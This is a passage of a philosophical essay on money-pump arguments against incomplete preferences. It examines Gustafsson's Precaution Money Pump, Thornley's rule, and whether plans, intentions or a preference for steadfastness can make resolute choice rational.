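Suppose the agent has adopted a maximal plan P that leads to outcome X, and has followed it as far as some node n. Any way of departing from P at n would lead to some outcome Y. The plan Q that makes the same choices as P before n and then departs in that way also leads to Y, and it was available at the outset. If the agent had preferred Y to X at the outset, it would have preferred Q to P, and P would not have been maximal. So the agent did not prefer Y to X then, and since its preferences have not changed, it does not prefer Y to X at n.

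A plan-keeper in such a tree therefore never has to choose against a preference, so the Conservative Approach never permits it to depart from its plan. It follows the plan to the end, and it doesn't prefer any other outcome it could have had to the one it gets. No money pump of this kind, however long, can exploit it.

The proof says nothing about agents whose preferences change, like the potential addict's, and it does not carry over to trees with chance events. Transitivity matters only for showing that a maximal plan exists, and for that it would be enough to rule out cycles. The candidate's preferences are cyclic, and each of the three plans that begin by refusing the bribe runs into trouble:

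| The candidate's plan | Where they prefer to depart | What they would rather have |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse everything and keep A | Node 3 | C |
| Refuse twice, then take C | Node 2 | B |
| Refuse once, then take B | Node 2 | A |

The remaining plan is to pay the bribe, which costs $20 and gains nothing. Unlike the collector, the candidate can be resolute only by overriding a preference, changing it, or finding some further motive for keeping the plan.

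Keeping to a plan can protect the collector where precaution cannot, as in the Dual-Souring Money Pump, which Gustafsson takes from Hammond. The collector first chooses between two branches. One leads to a choice between the egg less $1 and the album, and the other to a choice between the egg and the album less $1. In the single-souring pump, the collector could keep the egg as a precaution, but precaution doesn't help here because either branch could lead to the loss of $1. A collector who keeps to a plan can take the first branch and choose the album, or take the second and choose the egg, and loses nothing either way. Gustafsson bases his argument on a different pump, in which precaution itself harms the collector, because the exploiter in this one may merely end up trading the album for the egg.

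### The Precaution Money Pump

The collector starts with the egg and knows that up to four offers may come. The first is to pay $1 and keep the egg, and accepting it ends the offers. If the collector refuses, the second is the same deal for $2. If they refuse again, they can swap the egg for the album. If they refuse that too, they can swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

```
node 1 ── pay $1 ──> A−  (egg less $1)
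   │
   └─ refuse ─> node 2 ── pay $2 ──> A−−  (egg less $2)
                   │
                   └─ refuse ─> node 3 ── swap ──> B  (album)
                                   │
                                   └─ refuse ─> node 4 ── swap ──> B−  (album less $1)

│

└─ refuse ────> A  (egg)
```

The charges are too small to give the collector a preference between the egg and the album. In particular, the collector has no preference between the egg less $2 and the album, or between the egg and the album less $1.

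Gustafsson's principle of precaution (in full, Minimal Unidimensional Precaution) applies to an agent that knows its decision tree and can either take X now or go on to a choice between X− and Y. If X− is a souring of X, and the agent prefers X to X− but does not prefer Y to X−, the principle requires the agent to take X.

Working backwards from node 4 gives these results:

| Node | What the collector can take now | What going on may lead to | Verdict |
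| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | B− | A | Neither choice is irrational |
| 3 | B | A or B− | Precaution requires B |
| 2 | A−− | B | Neither choice is irrational |
| 1 | A− | A−− or B | Precaution requires A− |

At node 3, the collector would take the album, because they worry about ending up with the album less $1 when they could have had the album itself. This rules out the only way to get the egg for free. At node 2, the choice is then between the egg less $2 and the album, and the collector might take either. At node 1, they worry about ending up with the egg less $2, so they pay $1 to avoid it. The pump is forcing, and the whole loss happens in this one step, where the collector pays a dollar for an egg they could have kept for free.

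One might object that if refusing at node 1 is irrational, a collector who reached node 2 would have evidence that they do not always choose rationally, and so may have no reason to predict rational choices from there on. Gustafsson's answer assumes rationality, and trust in it, only at nodes the collector can reach without an irrational choice. Suppose they could rationally reach all the nodes. Then precaution would apply at node 3 and make refusing there irrational, so they could not rationally reach node 4. Suppose instead that they could rationally reach only nodes 2 and 3. They would take the album at node 3 and might take either option at node 2, so they would have to accept at node 1, which again contradicts the supposition. Finally, suppose they could rationally reach node 2 but go no further. They would then pay $2 there, which is plainly worse than paying $1 at node 1. Refusing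 at node 1 is therefore irrational in every case.

The sums can also be larger. If the gaps in the collector's preferences remain when the charges are somewhat higher, an exploiter can add an earlier choice to the decision tree, where the collector must either pay a large sum to be left alone or face a long series of such pumps.

A collector who keeps to a plan avoids these problems. Refusing every offer leads to the egg, and the collector prefers nothing else in the tree to the egg, so the plan is maximal. At node 4 they do not prefer the album less $1 to the egg, so the Conservative Approach requires them to keep the egg. Refusing at node 3 therefore leads to the egg, and the collector does not need to guard against ending up with the soured album. At nodes 1 and 2, the collector compares a free egg with one that costs $1 or $2, and refuses. The plan of refusing twice and then taking the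 album is also maximal, and the collector can follow it at node 2 to choose between two options when their preferences do not settle the choice.

But the plan blocks Gustafsson's argument only if it makes taking the album less $1 at node 4 irrational. Precaution guards against every outcome the agent could reach without irrationality, however unlikely the agent thinks it is. Gustafsson accepts that the Conservative Approach would defeat his pump if it were rationally required, but he denies that departing from a plan is irrational when one does not prefer keeping it.

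Suppose Rabinowicz is right about what agents may expect of themselves, but rationality does not require them to keep their plans. A collector might be certain that they will keep the egg at node 4. On Gustafsson's view they must still pay the dollar, to avoid a chain of events that begins with a choice they know they won't make. Precaution had the same awkward result for the collector who always favours family mementoes, except that now it costs money. This is a good reason to be suspicious of precaution, but anyone who rejects precaution still has to say which of its premises is false.

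Separability is the usual candidate for rejection. Another is the premise that an irrational sequence of choices must contain an irrational choice if the agent's beliefs and preferences are in order. Gustafsson reports a counterexample from Rabinowicz, who treats a preference gap as indecision between two complete rankings. One ranking puts the album above the egg, and the other puts it below the egg less $1. Swapping the egg for the album is fine on the first ranking, and swapping the album for the egg less $1 is fine on the second. Making both swaps is wrong on both rankings, because the agent ends up with the egg less $1, which each ranking puts below the egg. So the sequence is irrational even though neither swap is.

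Gustafsson replies that nobody chooses a whole sequence at once, so a ban on the sequence would never steer the agent away from the loss if it made no single choice irrational. This seems right, though a plan could still steer the agent away. If it did so by making the last swap irrational, separability would be the false premise.

### Thornley's rule

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed a rule that stops money pumps without relying on an adopted plan. The rule forbids an agent from choosing an option after turning down another that the agent prefers. Thornley proposed it while arguing that money pumps give us little reason to expect advanced artificial agents to have complete preferences, but it can apply to any agent. In the single-souring pump, a collector who has turned down the egg may not take the egg less $1, and so takes the album.

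Thornley argues that the rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences, given three assumptions:

- The agent's strict preferences are transitive.
- It knows in advance what offers it will get.
- It can use backward induction.

Thornley adds that if either of the last two fails, we can blame a loss on the agent's ignorance or poor reasoning rather than on its preferences.

His proof uses a small tree. At node 1 the agent can take A or go on to node 2, where it can take Y or Z. The agent looks ahead, so it does not go on if it prefers A to both Y and Z. Suppose the rule requires the agent to act against a preference at node 2. Then the rule must forbid one option, say Y, and leave the agent with Z, although the agent prefers Y to Z. The rule forbids Y only if the agent prefers A to Y. By transitivity, the agent also prefers A to Z, so it would not have gone on to node 2. The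 rule therefore never requires the agent to act against a preference at node 2.

The same reasoning works in larger trees without chance events. If the rule forbids Y, the agent has turned down something it prefers to Y. If the agent also prefers Y to Z, it prefers that same thing to Z, and the rule forbids Z as well. The rule therefore never forbids an option while permitting a less preferred one. As long as the agent avoids branches where the rule would forbid everything, it always has a permitted option, and no forbidden option that it prefers. (Chance events can break this guarantee.)

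In the Precaution Money Pump, the rule forbids paying $2 at node 2, because the collector has turned down the chance to pay $1. It also forbids choosing the album less $1 at node 4, because the collector has turned down the album. Refusing to pay at node 1 can then lead only to the egg or to the album. The collector prefers the egg to the egg less $1, and does not prefer the egg less $1 to the album. Refusing therefore has a possible advantage and no possible disadvantage, so a cautious collector refuses, whereas without the rule caution led the collector to pay the $1.

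The Conservative Approach and Thornley's rule give different verdicts at node 3. Suppose the collector planned to refuse everything and keep the egg, and has refused twice. The album is now on offer, and the collector feels like taking it, though they still have a gap between the album and the egg. The Conservative Approach forbids this, because they do not prefer the album to the egg, which the plan would give them. Thornley's rule permits it, because so far they have turned down only the egg less $1 and the egg less $2, and they prefer neither to the album.

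| Node | Conservative Approach, with a plan to keep the egg | Thornley's rule, with foresight | Status quo maintenance, starting with the egg |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| 2 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| 3 | Refuse | Take the album or refuse | Refuse |
| 4 | Keep the egg | Keep the egg | Keep the egg |

Taking the album at node 3 does the collector no harm, so avoiding exploitation does not require the extra strictness of the Conservative Approach. Thornley's rule also protects a collector who has chosen a bad plan, whereas the Conservative Approach relies on the collector choosing a good one. If a collector planned to move on from the egg and then take the egg less $1, Thornley's rule would forbid the last step.

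On the other hand, Thornley's rule depends more openly on options that are no longer available. Gustafsson considers a similar idea, "forward induction", in which the agent assumes that its past choices were rational. If moving on from the egg was rational, the collector must now take the album, since taking the egg less $1 would make moving on a mistake. Gustafsson rejects this because the loss of the egg is a sunk cost by node 2. At node 4 of the Precaution Money Pump, the album less $1 counts as ruled out under Thornley's rule only because the collector once turned down the album for free. A plan-keeper can point to their own decision to keep the egg.

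## Whether a past plan gives a reason to keep it

A plan-keeper can get through the Precaution Money Pump by planning to refuse every offer and keep the egg. The plan faces its hardest test at node 4, where the collector can still swap the egg for the album less $1. Gustafsson argues that this swap would not be irrational, even for a collector who had planned to keep the egg. He relies on four premises:

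1. At node 4 the collector has a gap between the egg and the album less $1. They had the same gap when they made the plan, so they never preferred ending up with the egg.
2. The only thing that counted against planning for the album less $1 was the chance to plan for the album itself.
3. By node 4 the collector has turned the album down and cannot get it back. Its loss is a sunk cost, which they bear whatever they do next.
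4. Only the agent's preferences among the options it still has should guide its choice.

Taking the album less $1 makes it look irrational to have refused the free album one step earlier, but Gustafsson holds that this does not affect whether the collector is rational at node 4.

Someone who defends plan-keeping can't dispute the gap or bring back the album, so they have to reject separability, the last premise, and explain what a plan adds. By node 4 the collector has lost the album but has also decided to keep the egg, and the defender must show that this decision makes the swap irrational.

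For precaution to apply, Gustafsson needs only that the swap at node 4 is not irrational. He doesn't call the swap permitted, because on his definitions, when an agent has a gap between two options, choosing either is neither permitted nor prohibited.

A requirement to keep the plan would be enough by itself to defend incomplete preferences, but a reliable expectation of keeping it would help only a defender who also rejects precaution.

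### Irrational series and irrational choices

A collector who refuses the free album and then pays a dollar for it has acted foolishly over the two steps, but we might fault the pair of choices without faulting either one. Gustafsson rules this out with the Principle of Rational Decomposition, a premise from his argument for precaution. The principle is that an irrational series of choices must contain an irrational choice if the agent's beliefs and preferences are in order.

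Gustafsson considers a standard kind of counterexample. Suppose, for example, that either of two pills would cure a patient, but both together would leave them worse off than neither, and the patient will in fact take neither. Taking either pill is then fine compared with not taking it, but taking both is not. He answers that such examples fail when one choice comes after the other. A patient who has already swallowed the white pill would plainly be wrong to take the blue one.

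The patient's past matters because the white pill is still in their body and affects what the blue one will do. The album the collector turned down doesn't affect what they can get at node 4.

The Principle of Rational Decomposition does not by itself rule out a requirement to keep one's plan. Gustafsson allows that rationality may include requirements that apply across time, and denies only that an agent could violate one without doing anything irrational at any particular moment. A collector who broke a requirement to keep their plan would break it at node 4, and so would act irrationally at that moment.

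### Abraham at the foot of the mountain

In *Are intentions reasons?*, Broome (2001) discusses a similar case without an exploiter. God tells Abraham to take his son Isaac to a mountain and sacrifice him. Obeying would show submission to God, and disobeying would save Isaac's life. Broome assumes that neither option is better than the other and that they are not equally good.

Abraham may therefore decide to obey, and he sets out. At the foot of the mountain he could still turn back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) explains that turning back is worse than never having set out, because the journey has badly damaged the trust between father and son. But turning back may still be neither better nor worse than the sacrifice. If Abraham turns back, he ends up with a worse outcome than if he had stayed home, although each choice seemed defensible when he made it.

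Abraham's choice has the same structure as the single-souring pump, with staying at home as the egg, turning back as the egg less $1, and the sacrifice as the album. Precaution therefore requires him to stay at home. That verdict, which many readers will welcome, doesn't depend on the value of Isaac's life. Suppose instead that Abraham could obey on the spot, while saving Isaac took a journey, and that abandoning the journey to obey would be slightly worse than obeying at once. Precaution would then require him to obey at once. In general, it forbids starting anything long when an incommensurable alternative is available now and would still be available later in a slightly worse form. It would therefore forbid many of the careers and degrees that people begin.

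A requirement to keep one's plans also has an awkward result. It permits Abraham to set out, but once he has decided to obey, it forbids him to turn back. The decision he made at home would make it irrational for him to spare his son at the foot of the mountain, even though he doesn't prefer the sacrifice.

Broome takes a milder view of decisions. He denies that Abraham's intention to sacrifice Isaac gives Abraham a reason to go through with it, but he thinks we must act on our intentions unless we deliberately repudiate them. Abraham therefore goes wrong if he wanders home while still intending the sacrifice, but not if he changes his mind first, and he needs no reason to change it.

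The requirement thus applies to a combination of attitudes and actions. *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?* (Broome 2005) describes a requirement of this kind for means and ends. Rationality requires that, if you intend an end and believe that some means is necessary to it, you intend the means. You can comply by intending the means or by giving up the end, so it doesn't follow that you have a reason to intend the means. Broome leaves open whether we always have a reason to do what rationality requires.

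Cullity (2008), in *Decisions, Reasons and Rationality*, shows how far reasons and rationality can diverge. In his version of the toxin puzzle, you win a million dollars if you form the intention to drink a toxin and keep that intention until midnight. A pharmacologist offers you a pill. It will make you intend to drink the toxin and believe that you must pick up the bottle to do so, but you will not intend to pick up the bottle. You have a decisive reason to take the pill, although it will make you irrational.

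This distinction helps the defender of resolute choice. Gustafsson's argument depends on whether the swap at node 4 is irrational, so it would be enough to show that rationality requires the collector to keep the egg, even if the plan gives the collector no reason to.

But Broome's requirement is too weak to stop the money pump. It forbids the collector to swap the egg only while they still intend to keep it, and they can repudiate that intention for no reason. They can therefore still reach the album less $1 without doing anything irrational, and precaution still applies at node 3. To block the argument, the defender needs a stricter rule that forbids the collector to give up the plan without a reason.

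### Intentions as reasons

A strict rule would be easier to defend if planning to keep the egg gave the collector a reason to keep it, since giving up the plan would then go against that reason. Most philosophers who have written on the matter deny that intentions create reasons. They object that an agent could otherwise "bootstrap" a reason into existence just by deciding to do something.

Broome gives the example of a trip to Paris. The reasons slightly favour staying, but you make a mistake in weighing them and decide to go. You notice the mistake before you have spent anything. Surely you should change your mind. But if your decision were itself a reason to go, it might be enough to make the reasons favour going, and then you ought to go because you had wrongly decided to.

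Cullity points out that the reasons for deciding to do something are normally just the reasons for doing it. The decision is a response to those reasons, so it is hard to see how a mistaken decision could add to them and make the action right.

Smith (2015), in *One dogma of philosophy of action*, thinks philosophers have accepted the objection too easily. The examples that support it involve faulty decisions, which tell us little about sound ones. Someone who discovers a mistake in their deliberation gains a strong reason to reconsider, which can defeat whatever reason the decision gave them. Smith treats decisions that people make against their own better judgement in the same way, and compares generalising from them to judging all tubas by the honks of one that has fallen down the stairs.

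Other mental states do seem to create reasons. If you love someone, you have a reason to treat them differently from people you don't love, and if you value counting blades of grass, you have some reason to count them. Smith finds no argument that intentions must be different. When the reasons on each side are perfectly balanced, or there is no determinate way to weigh them, Smith thinks a decision may settle what one ought to do. The paper concludes only that we should suspend judgement about whether intentions that come from sound deliberation are reasons.

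The defence therefore relies on an unsettled question. Even if Smith is right about ties, a reason that breaks a tie need not close a gap. If two options are equally good, even a slight additional reason decides between them. But the collector's gap remains after the loss of a dollar, and it could also remain after a small reason to follow the plan is added. If that reason were weighty enough to make the swap irrational, the collector would seem to have acquired a preference for keeping the egg, and the defence would no longer protect their original preferences.

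Cullity suggests that decisions sometimes matter by taking reasons away. Suppose you have sufficient reason to holiday in Melbourne, sufficient reason to holiday in Tasmania, and decisive reason not to do both. You decide on Tasmania, and a friend offers you some spare maps. You now have a reason to take a map of Tasmania but not one of Melbourne. Given that you are going to Tasmania and shouldn't go to both, you no longer have sufficient reason to go to Melbourne, even though the decision has added nothing in Tasmania's favour.

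This suits preference gaps better, because the decision doesn't have to outweigh anything. But Cullity assumes that you will act on the decision unless you change it. His argument can explain why a collector who plans to keep the egg shouldn't also clear a shelf for the album, but not what would be wrong with changing the plan.

### Changing one's mind for no reason

Michael Bratman holds that changing a plan without a reason can be irrational. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his view, we can pursue complex goals only because our plans structure our later reasoning. To benefit from planning, we have to recognise a general rational pressure to stick to a plan as long as there is no problem with it. If Abraham took his plan seriously, he would not turn back merely because turning back was no worse than going on.

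Bratman has also defended norms on intention by appealing to self-governance. As Smith summarises his argument about means and ends, keeping one's intentions coherent is part of governing oneself, and we have reason to govern ourselves, so we have reason to keep our intentions coherent. One could argue similarly about keeping intentions over time, since someone who drops each project as soon as an incommensurable one attracts them is hardly directing their own life.

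Bratman adds that planners should consider how they will see things when the plan is complete, and should normally avoid changes they will regret. This condition gives little reason against the swap at node 4. A collector who ends up with the album less $1 may regret having refused the free album, but has no cause to regret giving up the egg, which they didn't prefer to what they got. So Bratman's case against the swap has to rest on the general pressure to keep plans.

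According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bratman has more recently suggested that an agent whose plan conflicts with their preferences may be under rational pressure to change the preferences. That wouldn't help someone defending incomplete preferences, who needs the collector's preferences to stay incomplete.

Tenenbaum argues in *Minimalism about Intention* that there is no requirement to keep an intention at all. In one of his examples, borrowed from Bratman, a driver approaching a fork where both roads are equally good decides to go left, then turns right for no particular reason. It is hard to see what the driver has done wrong. Tenenbaum says that deciding in advance is still useful, even if it makes no difference to which turn is rational, because it saves the driver from deliberating with impatient cars behind. Deciding has this benefit because intentions normally last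 until we act on them, which can be true even if dropping one isn't irrational.

The driver loses nothing by switching. Tenenbaum therefore considers Larry, who regards playing professional football and being a stay-at-home father as incommensurable options. Larry decides on football and spends $200 on a ball and net. The next day he decides to stay at home instead, for which he needs a $200 instructional DVD. He has wasted the money he spent on the ball and net, just as Abraham has damaged Isaac's trust for nothing.

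To many people Larry seems irrational. Tenenbaum tests this reaction by changing the story. After Larry buys the ball and net, he thinks he hears his manager on the phone dropping him from the squad, so he gives up on football. Then he learns that the caller was his cousin, talking about ear drops. Without further thought, he decides to stay at home. Larry seems as foolish as before, but this time he had a reason to give up his intention. So a rule against giving up intentions without a reason cannot explain why he seems foolish.

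Tenenbaum thinks we are imagining that Larry will go on switching. At $200 a time he would soon be poor and have gained nothing, which would be irrational. But a pattern can be irrational when no particular instance is. Accepting every drink at a party would be disastrous, but it doesn't follow that you must refuse each one.

Tenenbaum also asks how the switch looks later, if life at home turns out just as Larry expected. Larry doesn't think that football would have been better, so it seems odd to say that he chose irrationally. But football is the wrong comparison. Larry could have had the same life at home and another $200 if he had chosen it at the start. He therefore did worse than he could have, though it remains unclear which of his choices to blame.

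Larry might instead be incoherent at a single time. He might be disposed to choose football over staying at home, but also to choose staying at home over football if staying at home cost $200 more. Tenenbaum allows that there may be a requirement against having both dispositions at once. It would apply to a collector who was disposed, at the same time, to turn down the album for the egg and to give up the egg for the album less $1. But a collector whose inclinations changed between node 3 and node 4 would not violate it, so the defender still can't show that the swap is irrational.

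On Tenenbaum's view, even Broome asks too much, because Larry only has to stop pursuing his intention to play football, not repudiate it. Someone who finds this too lax can still side with Bratman, but a general pressure to keep plans isn't obviously enough for the defence. If a mere change of inclination can override that pressure, the collector can make the swap without being irrational.

### Whether rationality applies across time

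The dispute between Bratman and his critics is part of a wider one about whether any requirements of rationality apply across time. Thoma reports that many decision theorists accept "time-slice rationality", the view that every requirement of rationality applies only at a single time. The Brains Blog's *Rational Powers in Action II* counts Bratman, Gauthier and McClennen among the opponents of this view, because they hold that an agent's past actions and attitudes can affect what is rational for it now.

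Brian Hedden (2015) disagrees. According to Yan's *Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice*, Hedden holds that, other things being equal, we should assess one person at two times as we would assess two different people. On this view, Abraham at the foot of the mountain has no more reason to keep to his earlier decision than to a neighbour's. Bratman would reply that the decision was Abraham's own, and that nobody can govern their life over time if their own decisions count for no more than a neighbour's. We can accept this reply only if we already think it matters to rationality that the two Abrahams are the same person, which Hedden denies.

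Chrisoula Andreou rejects time-slice rationality without giving plans any special authority. As Thoma explains, Andreou thinks the standards of instrumental rationality apply directly to a series of choices. If nothing unexpected happens, an agent should not end up in a worse "appraisal category" than it could have, for example with something unacceptable when it could have had something acceptable. This would forbid a ruinous series of trades, but not necessarily the loss of a single dollar, which may leave the collector in the same category.

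Before we condemn an agent for doing badly over a series of choices, we also need to know what it was trying to achieve. Thoma makes this point about expected utility theory in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018), where "separability" is a condition on preferences between uncertain prospects rather than a principle about decision trees. The best argument for the condition is that agents who violate it do badly by their own standards in some series of choices.

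Thoma asks whether an agent's attitudes to uncertain prospects help define its ends, or whether it values prospects only for their possible outcomes. In the first case, we can't show that its choices over time are irrational. In the second, Thoma holds that the argument for separability also fails. Instrumental rationality is therefore more permissive than expected utility theory.

The collector's decision tree contains no uncertainty, so they can't use Thoma's argument directly. They also can't easily say that losing the dollar served another of their ends. They preferred the album to the album less $1, and could have had the album without losing the dollar. They have done worse by their own preferences than they could have, and a critic of the money pump has to deny that this makes them less rational.

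### Three principles that conflict

Yan denies exactly that. The argument starts from three principles, each of which looks plausible:

- Comparative Money Pump Principle: where there is no risk, it is less rational to make a series of choices that one knows will turn out worse than another available series than to make one that one does not know will turn out worse than any other.
- Sequence-Constituent Principle: if one series is more rational than another, then some of the choices in them must differ in rationality, in a way that favours the more rational series.
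- Rationality-Availability Principle: where only the value of the options matters, one option is more rational than another only if some asymmetry in value between the available options favours it.

The Sequence-Constituent Principle resembles Gustafsson's Principle of Rational Decomposition, and the Rationality-Availability Principle resembles separability. A simplified version of Yan's argument uses two decision trees. Suppose the collector also has a gap between the egg less $1 (A−) and the album less $1 (B−).

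```
Tree 1:  start ── take the egg ────> A
           │
           └─ move on ─> choose between A− and B−

Tree 2:  start ── take the album ──> B
           │
           └─ move on ─> choose between A− and B−
```

In Tree 1, a collector who moves on and takes A− ends up with something worse than the egg, while one who takes B− ends up with something that is not worse than any other outcome in the tree. By the Comparative Money Pump Principle, moving on and taking B− is therefore the more rational series of choices. Both series begin with the same choice, so by the Sequence-Constituent Principle, taking B− at the end must be more rational than taking A−.

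In Tree 2 the album is available at the start instead of the egg, and the same reasoning makes A− the more rational choice at the end. But the final options are the same in both trees, so the Rationality-Availability Principle would require an asymmetry in value that favours both B− over A− and A− over B−, which is impossible.

Someone might reject the Sequence-Constituent Principle and say that a series of choices can be irrational even though each choice in it is rational. Yan asks what the collector should then do at the last node of Tree 1, where taking A− is a rational choice that completes an irrational series. If there is no overall answer, rationality splits into many separate verdicts, because every choice completes many series, including the series of all the choices one has ever made. If the overall answer always follows the verdict on the single choice, the verdict on the series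 never affects what the collector should do. If it sometimes follows the verdict on the series, past options affect what is rational now, and the Rationality-Availability Principle is false.

Yan defends that principle with an example about sunk costs from David Ramsay Steele. Hillary has paid for half a canal. If it wouldn't be worth finishing a natural channel that looked just like the half-built canal, then it isn't worth finishing the canal, whatever she has spent.

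One might object that an agent with a gap can consider its past options harmlessly. It uses them only to choose between options when neither is worse, whereas someone who commits the sunk cost fallacy takes a worse option. Yan agrees that this may be permissible, but denies that it could be required. If finishing the canal and leaving it are equally good, Hillary may finish it because she has already built half, but she may also ignore what she has built and leave it. To prevent every needless loss, rationality would have to require agents to take their past options into account.

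A plan-keeper can answer that a plan isn't just another sunk cost. The collector made the plan to settle what to do at node 4, whereas Hillary didn't pay for half a canal to settle whether to build the rest. That difference explains why it makes sense for the collector to consult the plan, but it doesn't yet show that ignoring it would be irrational.

Yan therefore rejects the Comparative Money Pump Principle, and supports the rejection with a game for two players who share the same preferences. The first player chooses between the egg and the album. The second then either keeps that choice or switches to a soured version of the other item. Both receive the result.

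| | Stay | Switch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose the egg | A | B− |
| Choose the album | B | A− |

Whichever result they reach, neither player could have got something they preferred by choosing differently alone.

If the players end up with the album less $1, the first player, by choosing differently alone, could only have changed the outcome to the egg less $1, and the second only to the egg. Neither player prefers either of those outcomes to the album less $1. But both would prefer the album, which they could have reached if both had chosen differently.

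Game theorists say something similar about the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. On the standard analysis, neither player is irrational to defect. Yan argues that we should be at least as lenient here, and that it makes no difference if the second player learns what the first has chosen, or if the players are parents choosing for their child, with the same preferences about what the child gets. A single agent choosing twice is in the same position, so it can money-pump itself without being less rational than an agent that avoids the loss.

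The analogy leaves out what matters most to a plan-keeper, because the two players have made no agreement. Yan explicitly sets resolute choice aside by assuming that the agent can't make commitments that change its preferences for later choices. If the parents had agreed in advance to stay with whatever the first one chose, we might well blame the second for switching. The game shows how to judge agents who choose without a plan, and a defender of plan-keeping can accept that judgement.

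Gustafsson can also resist by saying that moving on in Tree 1 was irrational, whatever the collector did next. On this view, a collector who moves on makes an irrational series of choices whether they then take A− or B−, and neither series is more rational than the other. Gustafsson too must then give up the Comparative Money Pump Principle, but he can still hold that needless losses are irrational.

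This is harder to accept when every first step could lead to a loss, as in the Dual-Souring Money Pump. If we extended Gustafsson's reasoning to that case, both first steps would be irrational, and the collector would have no rational choice. Gustafsson could treat this as more evidence that the collector's preferences are at fault, but someone who finds those preferences reasonable will suspect the reasoning instead.

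If Yan is right that it isn't irrational to move on from the egg and take the album, then it also isn't irrational to move on and take the egg less $1. Gustafsson's argument for precaution assumes that this second choice is irrational. Without precaution, his money pump no longer forces the collector to pay, and the collector can keep their incomplete preferences without keeping any plan. But they also lose the assurance that keeping a plan offered, since they may now give up a dollar without making any mistake.

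## Preferring to keep one's plans

Suppose the collector cares about keeping their plans. Swapping the egg for the album less $1 at node 4 would then go against one of their preferences, and Gustafsson agrees that it is irrational to act against one's preferences. Defenders of incomplete preferences would no longer need to show that rationality requires anyone to keep a plan. The second-order and fine-grained versions of resolute choice both work this way.

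### A preference for steadfastness

In the second-order version, the collector at node 2 of the single-souring pump still has a gap between the egg less $1 and the album. They take the album because they have a higher-order preference for steadfastness, meaning that they want to be someone who does what they planned.

Gustafsson attributes this version to a 1997 paper by McClennen, but McClennen may not have held it. Piper notes in *McClennen on Resolute Choice* that in the 1997 paper McClennen considers a person who just happens to value consistency with their earlier choices, and dismisses the case. Piper agrees, because whether someone has such a preference depends on arbitrary facts about them.

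The philosopher Katie Steele has objected that the extra level is unnecessary, and Gustafsson repeats the objection. The axioms of expected utility theory apply to an agent's all-things-considered preferences. The collector's wish to be steadfast protects them only if it determines what they do at node 2, and in that case they prefer, all things considered, taking the album as planned to taking the egg less $1. We may as well say that the collector cares about both what they end up with and whether they kept their plan, and include both when we describe the outcomes.

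### Putting the plan into the outcome

This is the fine-grained version, which Gustafsson finds in Mark Machina's work of 1989 and a 2009 paper by McClennen. "The album, as planned" and "the album, against the plan" now count as different outcomes. If the collector plans at the outset to move on and take the album, the single-souring tree becomes:

```
node 1 ──── keep the egg ─────────────> A, against the plan
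   │
   └─ move on ─> node 2 ── egg less $1 ─> A−, against the plan
                    │
                    └───── album ───────> B, as planned
```

Suppose the collector prefers "B, as planned" to both of the other outcomes. Backward induction then predicts that they will take the album at node 2, so they can safely move on at node 1. If they had planned to keep the egg, the labels would be different, and they would keep it.

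The Precaution Money Pump fails too, because at node 4 a collector who planned to keep the egg prefers "the egg, as planned" to "the album less $1, against the plan". They can then turn down all four offers, as a plan-keeper does.

The collector does all this without violating separability, because whether they kept their plan is a fact about each outcome they can still reach. Strictly speaking, they never face Gustafsson's pumps, because those pumps assume a gap in preferences at the last node, and this collector has a preference there.

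### How much the plan has to matter

The preference for keeping plans must be fairly strong to have this effect. A gap remains when either option is slightly improved, and having kept a plan may be only a slight improvement. If keeping a plan matters to the collector about as much as fifty cents, they may still have a gap at node 2 and lose the dollar.

One might therefore give the collector a preference modelled on the Conservative Approach. Keeping the plan would decide the matter whenever they have a gap between the objects themselves, and would give way whenever they prefer one object to the other. But such preferences form a cycle:

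| The collector prefers | to | because |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B, against the plan | B−, as planned | they prefer the album to the album less $1 |
| B−, as planned | A, against the plan | they have a gap between the objects, so the plan decides |
| A, against the plan | A−, as planned | they prefer the egg to the egg less $1 |
| A−, as planned | B, against the plan | they have a gap between the objects, so the plan decides |

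A collector who adopts only maximal plans and knows the whole tree will not face the choices in the first and third rows, but an unexpected offer could present them. The preferences are cyclic either way, so the collector would have defended their gaps by acquiring the same kind of preferences as the job candidate. The Conservative Approach avoids this problem because it is a rule for choosing, and an agent can follow it without preferring what it chooses.

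To avoid the cycle and still settle every gap in favour of the plan, the collector must sometimes be unwilling to break a plan even to gain a dollar. The same argument works for any larger sum that leaves the gaps open. So the collector must value keeping a plan, roughly, at least as much as the largest loss that would leave a gap open. For the egg and the album this might be a few dollars. But Larry, who was torn between football and staying at home, had a gap that stayed open despite a loss of $200, so he would have to care enough about sticking to a career plan to pass up $200 for it.

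### Machina's mother

A case from Machina (1989), *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, makes it easier to accept that an outcome's history can matter. A mother has a treat that she can't divide, and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent about which child gets it, but would rather toss a coin than choose one herself. She decides that Abigail will get the treat if the coin lands heads, and Benjamin if it lands tails. It lands heads, and she now prefers to give the treat to Abigail.

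The mother's preference seems reasonable, yet she would still be indifferent if she considered only who gets the treat. She seems to be taking into account a branch of the decision tree that she can no longer reach, where the coin lands tails and Benjamin gets the treat. If that is rational, perhaps the collector may also take into account the options they have turned down.

Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness. Abigail getting the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from Abigail getting it through favouritism. Once we describe the outcomes properly, the mother is choosing between ones she can still bring about, and the case doesn't support the idea that lost options matter in themselves.

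Bradley and Stefánsson argue in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* that a chance of getting a good can be valuable in itself, even to someone who ends up without the good. By tossing the coin, the mother gives each child an even chance. If she then changed her mind and ignored the result, she would take that benefit away.

This also explains why the mother shouldn't toss again when the coin lands heads. If that were her policy, Abigail would need two heads in a row and would have only a one-in-four chance of the treat, while Benjamin would have three in four. Bradley and Stefánsson add that whether the mother violates separability depends on how we describe the outcomes. She violates it if they include only who gets the treat, but if they also include the chances the children had, she formally complies, though perhaps not in spirit.

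Real people are often less steadfast than the mother. *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2018) reports a laboratory experiment in which the most common pattern was to choose the fair lottery beforehand and switch afterwards.

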